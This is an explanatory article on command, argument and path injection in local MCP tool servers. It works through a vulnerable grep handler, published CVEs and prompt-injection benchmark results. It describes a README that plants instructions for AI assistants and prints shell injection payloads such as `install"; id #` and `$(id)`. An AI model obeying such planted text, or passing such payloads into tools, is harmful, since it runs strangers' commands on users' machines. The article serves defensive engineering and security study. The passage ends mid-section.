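# Command, argument and path injection in local AI tool servers

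## What is a local tool server, and what happens when a model calls a tool?

A tool server is a program that offers an AI agent a set of operations, called tools, and carries them out on request. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions, such as looking something up, changing a file or starting a program, and then continue based on the results. A local tool server runs on the user's own computer, and much of its work is turning values written by the model into commands, file operations and scripts. If the server doesn't adequately check these values before passing them on, it can have the same flaws that programmers knew about decades before language models. For example, a search term can run as a command, or a file name can lead to a file the user never meant to share.

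Agents usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, describe it as the de facto standard and list Claude, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor among the platforms that have adopted it. A single server works with any agent that supports the protocol, so the maker of each agent doesn't have to write separate code for every database, calendar and code repository. In July 2026, the project reported that its main development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software, were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds presumably account for many of those downloads, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users.

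In MCP, the host is the application that the user has open, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. The host runs one client for each server, and each client maintains the connection to its server. A server can run locally or remotely. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the examples of a filesystem server that Claude Desktop launches on the user's machine and a server that the company Sentry runs on its own platform.

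A program that works with a user's notes, code repositories or editors generally has to run on the user's machine, where they are. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) adds that users who run the server's code in their own environment keep control of their credentials. A local server also needs no network set-up, because MCP can run entirely over the two channels a process normally starts with, standard input for incoming text and standard output for outgoing text. This transport is called stdio. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes each message as one line to the server's standard input and reads each reply as one line from its standard output. Model Context Protocol (2025) asked clients to support stdio whenever possible, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)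 ranks it as the simplest and most common transport for local tools.

The same guide describes stdio as strongly isolated because the server runs in its own process. A separate process does isolate memory, so a crash in the server need not crash the agent, but it does not isolate files. According to *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), local servers, which users mostly install as npm or Python packages, run under the local user's identity and can access that user's files.

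### One call from start to finish

Suppose Ana keeps her notes in `/home/ana/notes` and has installed a tool server with one tool, `search_text(pattern, folder)`. The tool uses `grep`, the standard Unix program for searching text, to look for a piece of text in all the files under a folder. Ana wants it to search only her notes.

The client first asks the server what it offers, with a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with a list, in which the entry for Ana's tool looks like this:

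```json
{
  "name": "search_text",
  "description": "Search Ana's notes for a piece of text. The folder must be /home/ana/notes or a folder inside it.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "pattern": { "type": "string", "description": "Text to look for" },
      "folder": { "type": "string", "description": "Folder to search" }
    },
    "required": ["pattern", "folder"]
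  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` part follows JSON Schema, a notation for specifying the fields a piece of data must have and their types. The host gathers such entries from all connected servers and gives them to the model along with the conversation. The model sees nothing else of the server, and Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* that this leaves the code behind a tool hidden from it. They connected to 100 open-source servers and collected 1,856 tools, all with a name, a description and an input schema. About 65% of the descriptions stated only the tool's basic function. Most of the tools operated an online platform or processed content, while 6.1% gave access to files and 5.0% ran commands in a terminal. The file and terminal tools were spread over many kinds of server, not just those for software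 developers.

Now Ana asks when her dentist appointment is. Tools in MCP are "model-controlled", in the phrase of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which means that the model can choose a tool without Ana naming it. It picks `search_text` and writes a value for each parameter. These values are the tool arguments. The client puts them into a message in JSON-RPC, a convention by which one program asks another to run a function:

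```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_text",
    "arguments": {
      "pattern": "dentist",
      "folder": "/home/ana/notes"
    }
  }
}
```

Over stdio, the message is a single line, and it also carries a `_meta` field with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. In older versions of MCP, the client and server exchanged those details once, in a handshake at the start of each connection. The July 2026 revision removed both the handshake and sessions. A server that needs to keep information between calls now returns a handle, an ordinary string that the model passes back as an argument in the next call, so the server receives one more kind of value from the model.

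When the message arrives, the server runs the function that belongs to the tool, its handler. Ana's is short:

```python
import subprocess

def search_text(pattern, folder):
    line = f'grep -rn "{pattern}" "{folder}"'
    done = subprocess.run(line, shell=True,
                          capture_output=True, text=True)
    return done.stdout
```

The handler inserts the two values into a line of text, has a shell carry out the line and collects whatever `grep` prints. The option `-r` makes `grep` search the folder and everything below it, and `-n` adds line numbers. The server then sends back the result under the same `id`, so that the client can match it to the request:

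```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "/home/ana/notes/health.md:14:dentist, Thursday 15 October, 9:30"
    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The text consists of the file, the line number and the line. The client passes the text to the model, which either answers Ana or makes another call. If the search had failed, the server could have set `isError` to true and described the problem, and the model could have tried again with different arguments.

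Nothing in this exchange restricted the search to Ana's notes. The model can read the limit in the tool's description, but the handler does not enforce it. The schema adds little protection, since it accepts any string, including a harmful one. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. It also recommends that clients show the inputs to the user before a call, and that a human should always be able to refuse one. But programmers have to implement these rules. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIPER-MCP* that the protocol standardises the format of a call and leaves its safety to the software at either end. Ana's server could have no validation at all and still pass as a working MCP server.

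### How a program starts, and what a shell adds

To start a program, an operating system needs five things:

- the program file;
- a list of command-line arguments, the strings that the program receives when it starts;
- an environment, which is a set of named values such as `HOME=/home/ana` and often includes access keys;
- a working directory, the folder from which the program looks up relative file names;
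- a user identity, which determines what the program may touch.

On Linux and macOS, the process that starts a program supplies the file to run, the argument list and the environment. The new program normally inherits that process's working directory and user identity.

An MCP client configures a local server's process when it launches the server. In ExMCP, an Elixir library for writing MCP software, the developer specifies a command and its arguments, and can also set a working directory and environment. Padilla describes local servers as inheriting the process environment, but ExMCP by default passes on only a short list of variables plus any the developer adds. How much a server inherits, including any keys, therefore depends on the client.

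A program receives each element of an argument list as one string. If an element is `dentist; Thursday`, the string includes the space and the semicolon. Each program has its own rules for interpreting the string. `grep`, for example, treats an element that begins with a hyphen, such as `-rn`, as a set of options.

A shell, such as bash on Linux or cmd.exe on Windows, works from a line of text instead, and derives from it which programs to start and with which arguments. A Unix shell splits the line at spaces, except inside quotation marks, which it then removes. It replaces `$HOME` with the value from the environment and `*.md` with the names of matching files. A semicolon outside quotation marks ends one command and lets another begin, and a vertical bar feeds the output of one program into the next. All of this suits people who type commands for a living. Programmers use it as well, partly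 out of habit and partly because one formatted string is quicker to write than a list. The setting `shell=True` in Ana's handler requests it, and as a result three programs take part in her search:

| | Tool server | Shell | `grep` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program file | `/usr/bin/python3` | `/bin/sh` | `/usr/bin/grep` |
| Argument list | `python3`, `notes_server.py` | `sh`, `-c`, `grep -rn "dentist" "/home/ana/notes"` | `grep`, `-rn`, `dentist`, `/home/ana/notes` |
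| Environment | from the client | from the server | from the shell |
| Working directory | `/home/ana` | `/home/ana` | `/home/ana` |
| User identity | `ana` | `ana` | `ana` |

The model wrote `dentist` as a separate value, and `grep` receives it as one. In between, it is part of a longer command line, and the shell uses only the quotation marks around it to find where it begins and ends. Python can also start `grep` without the shell. The call `subprocess.run(["grep", "-rn", pattern, folder])` passes on the argument list in the last column unchanged.

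### Where a value can go wrong

In security research, a sink is the call where a value takes effect. In Ana's server the sink is `subprocess.run`. In other servers it may be a call that opens a file or fetches a web address. A taint-style flaw lets untrusted input reach a sink without an adequate check. The name comes from a method of analysis that marks outside values as tainted and follows them through the code. Sun and colleagues apply this method to MCP by treating the parameters of every tool handler as tainted. They leave out tools whose declared purpose is to run any command, since that behaviour is expected. `search_text` has no such purpose, and both its arguments go from the message to the sink without a check, so it has a taint-style flaw even though ordinary searches work correctly.

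What the flaw amounts to depends on where the value ends up:

- A shell can read the value as a further command, which is command injection (CWE-78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw).
- The program that the server starts can read the value as one of its own options, with no shell involved, which is argument injection (CWE-88).
- A file path can lead outside the folder to which the developer meant to limit access, which is path traversal (CWE-22).
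- Another interpreter, such as a database engine or a scripting language, can read the value as code if the server pastes it into a query or a script.

The attacker who matters is someone other than Ana, who has no reason to do any of this to herself. This attacker can influence text that the model reads, but controls neither the server's code nor the command that starts it. Sun and colleagues assume such an attacker, who never calls the server directly or tampers with its messages. Shi and colleagues likewise treat the server, its provider and the channel between client and server as trusted. The attacker might put instructions in a web page that Ana later saves among her notes, hoping that the model will follow them. This is known as indirect prompt injection.

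Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers stronger attackers, who put a malicious start-up command in a client's configuration or hide harmful code in the server before anyone installs it. They need no flaw in a handler, because their own code already runs on the machine. Padilla considers attackers who send requests straight to servers on the public internet. Stdio protects Ana against them, since her server has no network address. But stdio does not keep out text, because whatever the agent reads, such as a web page, a README or a line that `grep` found, goes to the same model that writes the next `pattern` and `folder`.

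## Why should arguments written by a model be treated as an attacker's input?

Suppose Ana finds a small note-taking program on GitHub and asks her assistant whether it would suit her. The model reads the program's README with a web tool that comes with the host. A stranger wrote that README, and among the installation steps is a sentence meant for AI assistants, which tells them to search the user's notes for a piece of text that the stranger has chosen. If the model complies, Ana's server receives these arguments:

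```json
"arguments": {
  "pattern": "install\"; id #",
  "folder": "/home/ana/notes"
}
```

`id` is a harmless program that prints the current user's name and groups. The quotation mark after `install` closes the one that the handler opened, and the shell takes what follows as a second command. Ana's search tool has now run a program that someone else picked. The value got there in five steps:

1. The attacker wrote a sentence in a place where agents read.
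2. The host fetched the page and added it to the model's context, the single stretch of text that also holds Ana's question and the tool descriptions.
3. The model wrote a call to `search_text` and copied the attacker's string into `pattern`.
4. The client put the call into a JSON-RPC message and wrote it to the server's standard input.
5. The handler inserted the string into its command line and started the shell.

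The attacker took part only in the first step, perhaps months before Ana asked her question, and never connected to her server. The attacker had to guess that some readers would have a tool like hers, but the code and tool names of open-source servers are public. Ana's server didn't need web access either, because the text came in through another tool.

A README is one of many places where an attacker can put injected text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which the organisers placed such text where an outsider could plausibly write. In coding tasks, it appeared in places such as code comments, configuration files and the descriptions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository. In other tasks, it appeared in a field of a tool's result, such as a message or a product review,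 or in an advertisement on a web page. The attackers usually had to make the agent take an action close to what it was already doing, and in most scenarios they also had to make its final answer hide that action. Ana could likewise get a sensible opinion of the program without being told about the search.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has rights that an attacker lacks and the attacker gets it to use them. Ana's server can read her files, which the stranger can't access. The server accepts the value because it comes from her agent, and the agent sends it because the model wrongly treated a sentence in a web page as a request.

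In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why a model can mistake data for instructions. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can mark part of the sequence as data and train the model to give it less authority, but the model itself has no boundary between data and instructions. He contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command. A parameterised query prevents that by keeping the command and the values separate, so the database never reads a value as a command. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a similar remedy.

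The server is different because it is ordinary code. Ana's handler has the same kind of flaw as code open to SQL injection, and the fix is similar. If the handler passes the pattern to `grep` as one element of an argument list, no shell interprets it. The model would still have made the call that the stranger wanted, but the call would only have searched for an odd string and found nothing.

David C advises designers to assess a tool as if the attacker had direct access to it. For Ana, that means asking whether she would let a stranger call `search_text` with any two strings.

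### Why developers miss it

Web developers treat form input as an attacker's because anyone on the internet can type into a web form, but the profession learned this slowly. By David C's account, SQL injection attacks began in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare only after a decade of data leaks led to better defaults. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) write that a conventional web application validates user input before it reaches the database, whereas in MCP the input passes through a model, which validates it weakly, and then through a client, which doesn't validate it at all.

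The arguments in a tool call can contain an attacker's text even when the user's own assistant sends them. The model may have taken a value from Ana's question or from a README, and nothing in the `tools/call` message records which. A well-formed value can still be dangerous, as `install"; id #` is. A local pipe opens no port to strangers, but their text can still reach the server through the model.

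Developers may also wrongly assume that the host has checked the call. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) compared what models returned with what four hosts did (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline), and found that the hosts ran the model's choice of tool and parameters without independently verifying either. Hosts would even call a tool that no longer existed if its name was still in the conversation. As Sun and colleagues observe, in practice the agent has to construct arguments safely, but its model cannot determine whether a quotation mark is harmless or dangerous in a given tool.

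### How often do current models follow injected instructions?

Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In 41 scenarios of tool use, coding and computer use, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These attackers had unusual advantages because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which call they had to get the model to make. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

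Those were models of late 2025. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A later set of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers selected because they worked across models, appears in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. The card also covers two tests with attackers who adapt to the model:

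| Setting | Model | Success per attempt | Success with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (tool use, coding, computer use) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Same benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Coding, without safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
| Coding, with probes | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
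| Browser, without safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
| Browser, with auto mode | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |

All these figures are for models that reason at length before they answer. Probes are programs that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous calls. The figures come from Anthropic's own tests of its models and a rival's, but OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are similar. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the model scored above 97% on several indirect injection benchmarks for developer tools and browsing, so it may have failed up to about 3% of the time.

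Cheaper models tend to be worse at resisting attacks. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5 as roughly level with Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers, but behind Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

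A low success rate also depends on who is attacking. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in the open competition, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single attempts succeeded in a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's environment and ran an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, where human attackers had succeeded in only a small share. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In the July system card, between 7% and 17% of coding attempts succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.8, depending on whether it reasoned first. The tests may well differ, and a stronger attacker seems to me a more likely explanation than a weaker model.

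### Why a small rate is still unsafe

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the 0.2% that Anthropic measured for Opus 5, this chance is 3% after 15 attempts, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000. It first exceeds 50% at the 347th attempt.

Measured attack success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula predicts 38% after 15 attempts, but the benchmark result was 20%. For Opus 4.5, it predicts 99% after 100 attempts, but The Decoder reports 63%. Attempts are not independent, because nearly every attack fails in some situations, while an early attempt succeeds in others. In 27 of the coding test's 40 scenarios, all 200 attempts against Opus 5 failed. An attacker who keeps trying against one well-defended target may therefore never succeed.

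A public README is different because each reader's agent is a new attempt. The expected number of successes is *n* × *p*, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 10,000 agents with a vulnerable server read the page, a success rate of 0.2% means 20 compromised machines. Real attackers know less about their targets than those in the benchmark, so the true rate could be far lower, but even a rate of 0.01% would mean one compromised machine. Anthropic also notes that one text on a public page can affect any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to target anyone in particular.

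### Would better models or user approval be enough?

Server-side checks are arguably becoming less pressing. Opus 5 cut the attack success rate in the coding test from 7.03% to 0.56% in one model generation, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the next model as more resistant still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Shi and colleagues propose putting security guidance in tool descriptions instead of fixing the code, and report an attack success rate of 0.13% on a benchmark of 792 malicious prompts.

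Defenses against prompt injection have improved, but a server's developer can't count on them. MCP lets any compatible agent use the server, so the model behind a call may be Opus 5 or something much weaker. In the browser test, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards on, but attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without them. Even with the safeguards, zero successes in 1,290 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 0.2%. More training doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain one attack repeated many times. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

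User approval may also fail to stop a malicious argument. Li and Gao found that hosts ask users to confirm each call by default, but also offer an auto-run mode that skips confirmation for some or all tools. Huang and colleagues point to approval fatigue, where users accept requests unread after seeing many harmless ones, and to dialogs that make long values hard to inspect. Even an attentive user may not know enough to judge a request. Ana would have to notice a stray quotation mark in a search term and know that her server uses a shell.

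Better models and careful users reduce how often a bad value reaches the handler, but they don't change what the handler does with it. Fixing the shell call in `search_text` takes one line of code.

### What counts as a flaw?

Some tools are meant to run commands. Suppose Ana also had a tool `run_command(command)`, and the README led the model to call it with `id`. The server would start `id`, as its author intended, which is why Sun and colleagues exclude such tools. If `search_text` starts `id`, however, its author has made a mistake, because nobody who installs a search tool agrees to that.

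One case is bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop inside a container, a partly isolated environment. Its tool for writing files inserts the given path into a shell command that runs with administrator rights. A crafted path can therefore make the tool run any command as administrator within the container, although it is meant only to write files.

Whether a call exposes a flaw depends on what the tool is supposed to do. Ana's tool description limits searches to her notes, so a search of `/home/ana/.ssh`, where many people keep their login keys, exposes a flaw. If the description offered to search any folder, the same call would be within the tool's purpose, but no safer. An injected instruction can also do harm without any flaw in the tools, for example by having the model search Ana's notes for passwords and send them elsewhere with another tool.

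The risk from powers that a tool is meant to have must be addressed outside its handler. David C cites a rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in an online discussion, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's README would then have no access to `run_command`. The rule works only if the other tools do no more than they are supposed to do. A user might sensibly let `search_text` run automatically but require approval for every terminal command, and the flaw in the handler would let the model run terminal commands through `search_text` without that approval.

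## How does a tool argument become a shell command?

When a handler pastes a search term into a command line, a quotation mark, dollar sign or line break in the term can change which programs the shell starts. Which characters can do this depends on where they appear in the line.

### How a POSIX shell reads a line

POSIX is the standard that Unix-like systems share. Its chapter on the shell, The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), sets out the order in which a shell does its work:

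1. The shell takes in the text from a file or, as in Ana's server, from the `-c` option.
2. It divides the text into words and operators such as `;`, and treats quoted characters as part of a word.
3. It groups the words and operators into commands.
4. It expands the words of each command. It replaces variables with their values and `$(id)` with the output of the program `id`, splits unquoted results at spaces, fills in file names for patterns and, last of all, removes the quotation marks.
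5. It carries out redirections such as `> file` and starts the program with the remaining words as its arguments.

The shell looks for operators in step 2 and expands variables only in step 4. If the shell variable `p` holds `x; id`, the command `grep -rn $p` runs only `grep`, with `x;` and `id` among its arguments, because the shell has already looked for operators by the time it expands `$p`. Ana's handler, however, pastes the model's text into the command before step 1. When the shell starts, the programmer's text and the model's text are already a single string, with nothing to mark where one stops and the other begins.

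Which characters matter depends on the shell's quoting state at that point in the line:

| State | Characters with a special meaning | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Unquoted | `&` `;` `<` `>` `(` `)` `$` `\` `"` `'`, vertical bar, backquote, space, tab and newline; in some positions also `*` `?` `[` `]` `^` `-` `!` `#` `~` `=` `%` `{` `,` `}` | a quotation mark, which opens one of the other two states |
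| Double-quoted | `$`, backquote and `\` | the next `"` without a backslash before it |
| Single-quoted | none | the next `'` |

Backquotes are an older way of writing `$(...)`. Inside double quotes, a backslash has a special meaning only before `$`, a backquote, `"`, another backslash or a newline. A `#` starts a comment only at the beginning of a word, so `C#` is harmless.

Double quotes protect spaces and semicolons but leave the dollar sign active, which can cause errors even without an attacker. If Ana searches for `$50 deposit`, the shell replaces `$5` with the value of an empty variable, so `grep` searches for `0 deposit`. Her results include deposits of `$30` and `$400` as well as `$50`, and she may never notice why.

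### Breaking `search_text`

For the pattern from the stranger's README, `install"; id #`, Ana's handler gives the shell this line:

```sh
grep -rn "install"; id #" "/home/ana/notes"
```

The semicolon is unquoted and ends the first command, so the shell executes two programs:

1. `grep`, with the arguments `-rn` and `install`;
2. `id`, with no arguments.

Everything from `#` onwards is a comment, including the handler's closing quotation mark and the folder. If that quotation mark were not commented out, the line would contain an odd number of quotation marks, and the shell would report a syntax error and run neither program. GNU `grep` with `-r` and no folder searches the working directory, which for Ana's server is `/home/ana`, so the first command returns every line in her home folder that contains "install". The output of `id` follows on the same channel, and the server sends both outputs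 to the model as the search result.

The pattern `$(id)` needs no quotation mark at all:

```sh
grep -rn "$(id)" "/home/ana/notes"
```

Again two programs run, in the opposite order:

1. `id`, whose output the shell collects;
2. `grep`, with the arguments `-rn`, `uid=1000(ana) gid=1000(ana) groups=1000(ana)` and `/home/ana/notes`.

The double quotes keep the output of `id` together as one argument, but they do not stop `id` from running. `grep` searches the notes for that output and presumably finds nothing, so the model receives an empty result that looks like any unsuccessful search. Researchers who test for the flaw therefore often use `$(id>/tmp/TEST)`, which writes the output to a file, and then check whether the file exists. The `folder` argument is also in double quotes on the same line, and both values work there too.

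### Which calls start a shell?

A handler contains this flaw only if it makes a call that starts a shell, and the call's name does not reliably show whether it does. In Node.js, the system on which most JavaScript servers run, `exec` starts a shell, but the traditional Unix function of the same name and Python's `os.execv` do not. Node.js' *Child process* lists `/bin/sh` as the default shell on Unix and tells programmers never to pass unsanitised user input to `exec`.

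| Language | Always starts a shell | Starts a shell on request |
|---|---|---|
| Node.js | `exec`, `execSync` | `spawn`, `spawnSync`, `execFile` and `execFileSync` with `shell: true` |
| Python | `os.system`, `os.popen`, `subprocess.getoutput`, `subprocess.getstatusoutput`, `asyncio.create_subprocess_shell` | `subprocess.run`, `Popen`, `call`, `check_call` and `check_output` with `shell=True` |
| C | `system`, `popen` | |
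| PHP | `exec`, `system`, `shell_exec`, `passthru` | |

Two uses of these calls look safer than they are. If a programmer passes an array of arguments to `spawn` in Node.js but also sets `shell: true`, Node.js joins the elements with spaces, without escaping them, and the shell parses the result as one line. A call can also start a shell directly, as `subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", line])` does in Python, and a search for `shell=True` will miss it.

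### Flaws in published servers

Many published servers have the same mistake as `search_text`. mcp-package-docs, which looks up the documentation of software packages, didn't even put quotation marks around the value. For packages in the language Go, its handler contained these lines, shortened here to the simpler of two cases:

```js
const cmd = `go doc ${packageName}`
const { stdout } = await execAsync(cmd)
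```

`execAsync` wraps `exec` so that other code can run while the command does. The advisory, which the security company Miggo reproduces, gives `$(id>/tmp/TEST)` as a package name. The server replied that it could not find a package called `$(id>/tmp/TEST)`, but `/tmp/TEST` contained the output of `id`. Because the reply repeated the original argument, a user would have seen a failed lookup of an oddly named package and no sign that a program had run.

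GitLab's *CVE-2025-54073* (2025) lists every version before 0.1.28 as affected and puts the flaw under CWE-77, a broader category that includes CWE-78. The maintainer issued a fix a little over two hours after the first report, but anyone who had installed an older version still had to replace it. He then deprecated the package because he no longer developed it.

context-sync shows that quotation marks don't remove the problem. The server has a tool named `git` that performs several operations of the version-control program Git. Sun and colleagues found that the handler inserts the `path` argument between double quotes in a string and passes the string to `execSync`. This is Ana's handler in another language, and a value that closes the quotation mark, adds a command and ends in `#` breaks it in the same way. They also noticed that models tended to tidy up such values on the way, by escaping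 the quotation mark or substituting an ordinary file name. They got the value through in the end, so the tidying is at most a delay.

The flaw is probably CVE-2026-7062, which OSV's *CVE-2026-7062* (2026) places in the file `src/git-integration.ts` of version 2.0.0. MidA's *Intina47 context-sync 2.0.0 OS Command Injection* (2026) lists `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, as one command that the input reaches. MidA expects full compromise of the machine, while the OSV record rates the effects as low. That rating is hard to reconcile with a flaw that lets an attacker run any command. Snyk's *@context-sync/server@0.6.0* lists no fixed version.

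In godot-mcp, a server for the game engine Godot, one helper function made many tools vulnerable. GCVE's *GHSA-8JX2-RHFH-Q928* (2026), a copy of GitHub's February 2026 advisory, traces the flaw, CVE-2026-25546, to the function `executeOperation`. This function passed the argument `projectPath` to `exec`, and the tools for creating scenes, adding nodes and loading images all accepted that argument. A reviewer who read only the handlers of those tools could have missed that the argument reached a shell. The maintainer fixed all of them in version 0.1.1 by replacing `exec` with `execFile`, which passes arguments as a list and does not start a shell by default.

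The same mistake is easier to exploit when a server listens on a network. In April 2026, researchers confirmed that the `domain_lookup` module of profullstack/mcp-server also built a shell command from its input. According to Averlon's *GHSA-v6wj-c83f-v46x*, the server accepted requests on all network interfaces without authentication. An attacker who could reach the server could exploit the flaw without going through a model or a user, and it scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. CVE-2025-54073, which requires the user's agent to pass on the value, scored 7.5.

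Codehooks, a platform for databases and small server programs, has an MCP server whose authors had thought about security but protected only the output. Node.js Security's *Command Injection Vulnerability Discovered in Codehooks MCP Server* shows the essential call, here without its time limit:

```js
exec(`coho ${command} --admintoken ${config.adminToken}`)
```

`coho` is the platform's command-line program, and the token gives administrator access. The function replaced the token with asterisks in its logs and results, and kept a masked copy of the line in a variable named `safeCommand`. But it left `command` unchanged, so if the value is `query --collection users; id #`, the shell runs `coho`, then `id`, and treats the token as part of a comment.

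### Why home-made quoting fails

A programmer who learns of the flaw will often try to repair the string. git-mcp-server, another server for Git, contained such a repair. When it created a repository, it put a backslash before every double quotation mark in the name of the first branch:

```js
command += ` -b "${branchNameToUse.replace(/"/g, '\\"')}"`;
```

This stops a plain `main"; id #`. But Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53107 @cyanheads/git-mcp-server* reproduces an advisory in which the branch name `$(id>/tmp/TEST2)` still ran `id`, because the shell runs `$(...)` even inside double quotes, so the attack needs no quotation mark. The next statement in the same function added the folder's path to the command line with no escaping.

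The repair fails even for quotation marks if the value brings its own backslash. For the branch name `main\"; id #`, the code adds a second backslash and produces this:

```sh
git init -b "main\\"; id #" "/tmp/REPO"
```

The shell reads the two backslashes as one literal backslash, and the quotation mark after them closes the string. Ana would meet the same difficulties if she tried to repair `search_text` piece by piece:

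| Attempted repair | Pattern that still runs `id` | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single quotes around the value | `install'; id #` | The value closes the single quotes |
| A backslash before each `"` | `$(id)` | `$` keeps its meaning inside double quotes |
| A backslash before each `"` | `install\"; id #` | The value's backslash cancels the added one |
| Removing `"` and `$` | `` `id` `` | Backquotes also run a command |
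| Removing `;`, `&` and vertical bars | `install"`, a newline, then `id #` | A newline ends a command too |

A JSON string can contain a newline, so the last pattern passes through the protocol. Every repair in the table handles some dangerous characters and misses others. The advisory for git-mcp-server lists only `|`, `>` and `&&` as examples, and a programmer who removed just those three would leave other dangerous characters in place. These repairs can also break legitimate searches. If `&` is removed, Ana can no longer find "R&D", and if the value is wrapped in single quotes, a search for "Ana's" produces a syntax error.

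A programmer could correctly escape all four characters that are special inside double quotes, including the backslash. But they must do this for every value in every command, and missing one is enough to allow injection, as git-mcp-server shows.

Some advice on preventing injection has similar gaps. Node.js Security recommends `execFile`, which works, but also suggests checking the first word of a command against a list of permitted ones. If a server kept `exec`, this check would accept `query --collection users; id #` because its first word, `query`, is permitted. The article also suggests adding `--` to the command line, which many programs treat as the end of their options. A shell still interprets special characters after `--`, so an injected `id` ran in git-mcp-server even though the command for adding files included `--`.

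### What correct escaping does

Single quotes are the easiest basis for correct escaping, since only one character can end them. The method is to put the value in single quotes and treat each single quotation mark inside it separately. Python's function `shlex.quote` does this by closing the single quotes, adding the mark between double quotes and opening single quotes again. "Ana's" becomes:

```sh
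'Ana'"'"'s'
```

The shell reads three quoted pieces, `'Ana'`, `"'"` and `'s'`, with no space between them. As Greg's Wiki explains, adjacent pieces in any style of quoting form a single word, so `grep` receives `Ana's`. The two harmful patterns become `'install"; id #'` and `'$(id)'`, and the shell treats every character inside the quotes literally. No characters need to be removed from the patterns, and all of Ana's searches work.

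The handler must use the function's result without quotation marks of its own:

```python
line = f'grep -rn {shlex.quote(pattern)} {shlex.quote(folder)}'
```

If the programmer leaves the old double quotes in place, the shell receives `"'$(id)'"`. Inside double quotes, the shell treats single quotes as ordinary characters, so `id` still runs. The handler would probably pass a code review because it visibly calls the right function.

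Correct escaping also depends on which shell reads the line. Farris (2020), in *subprocess docs don't qualify the instruction to use shlex.quote by OS*, reported that a value escaped with `shlex.quote` could still start the calculator on Windows, where cmd.exe follows different rules. Even correct escaping only ensures that `grep` receives a value exactly as given. The pattern `--version` contains no special shell characters, so `shlex.quote` returns it unchanged, and `grep` prints its version number instead of searching.

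### Shells at second hand

A handler can avoid the shell on its own machine and still send a value to one elsewhere. Suppose Ana keeps older notes on a network drive called `nas`, and her server searches them through `ssh`, the standard program for running commands on another machine:

```python
subprocess.run(["ssh", "nas", "grep", "-rn", pattern, "/srv/notes"])
```

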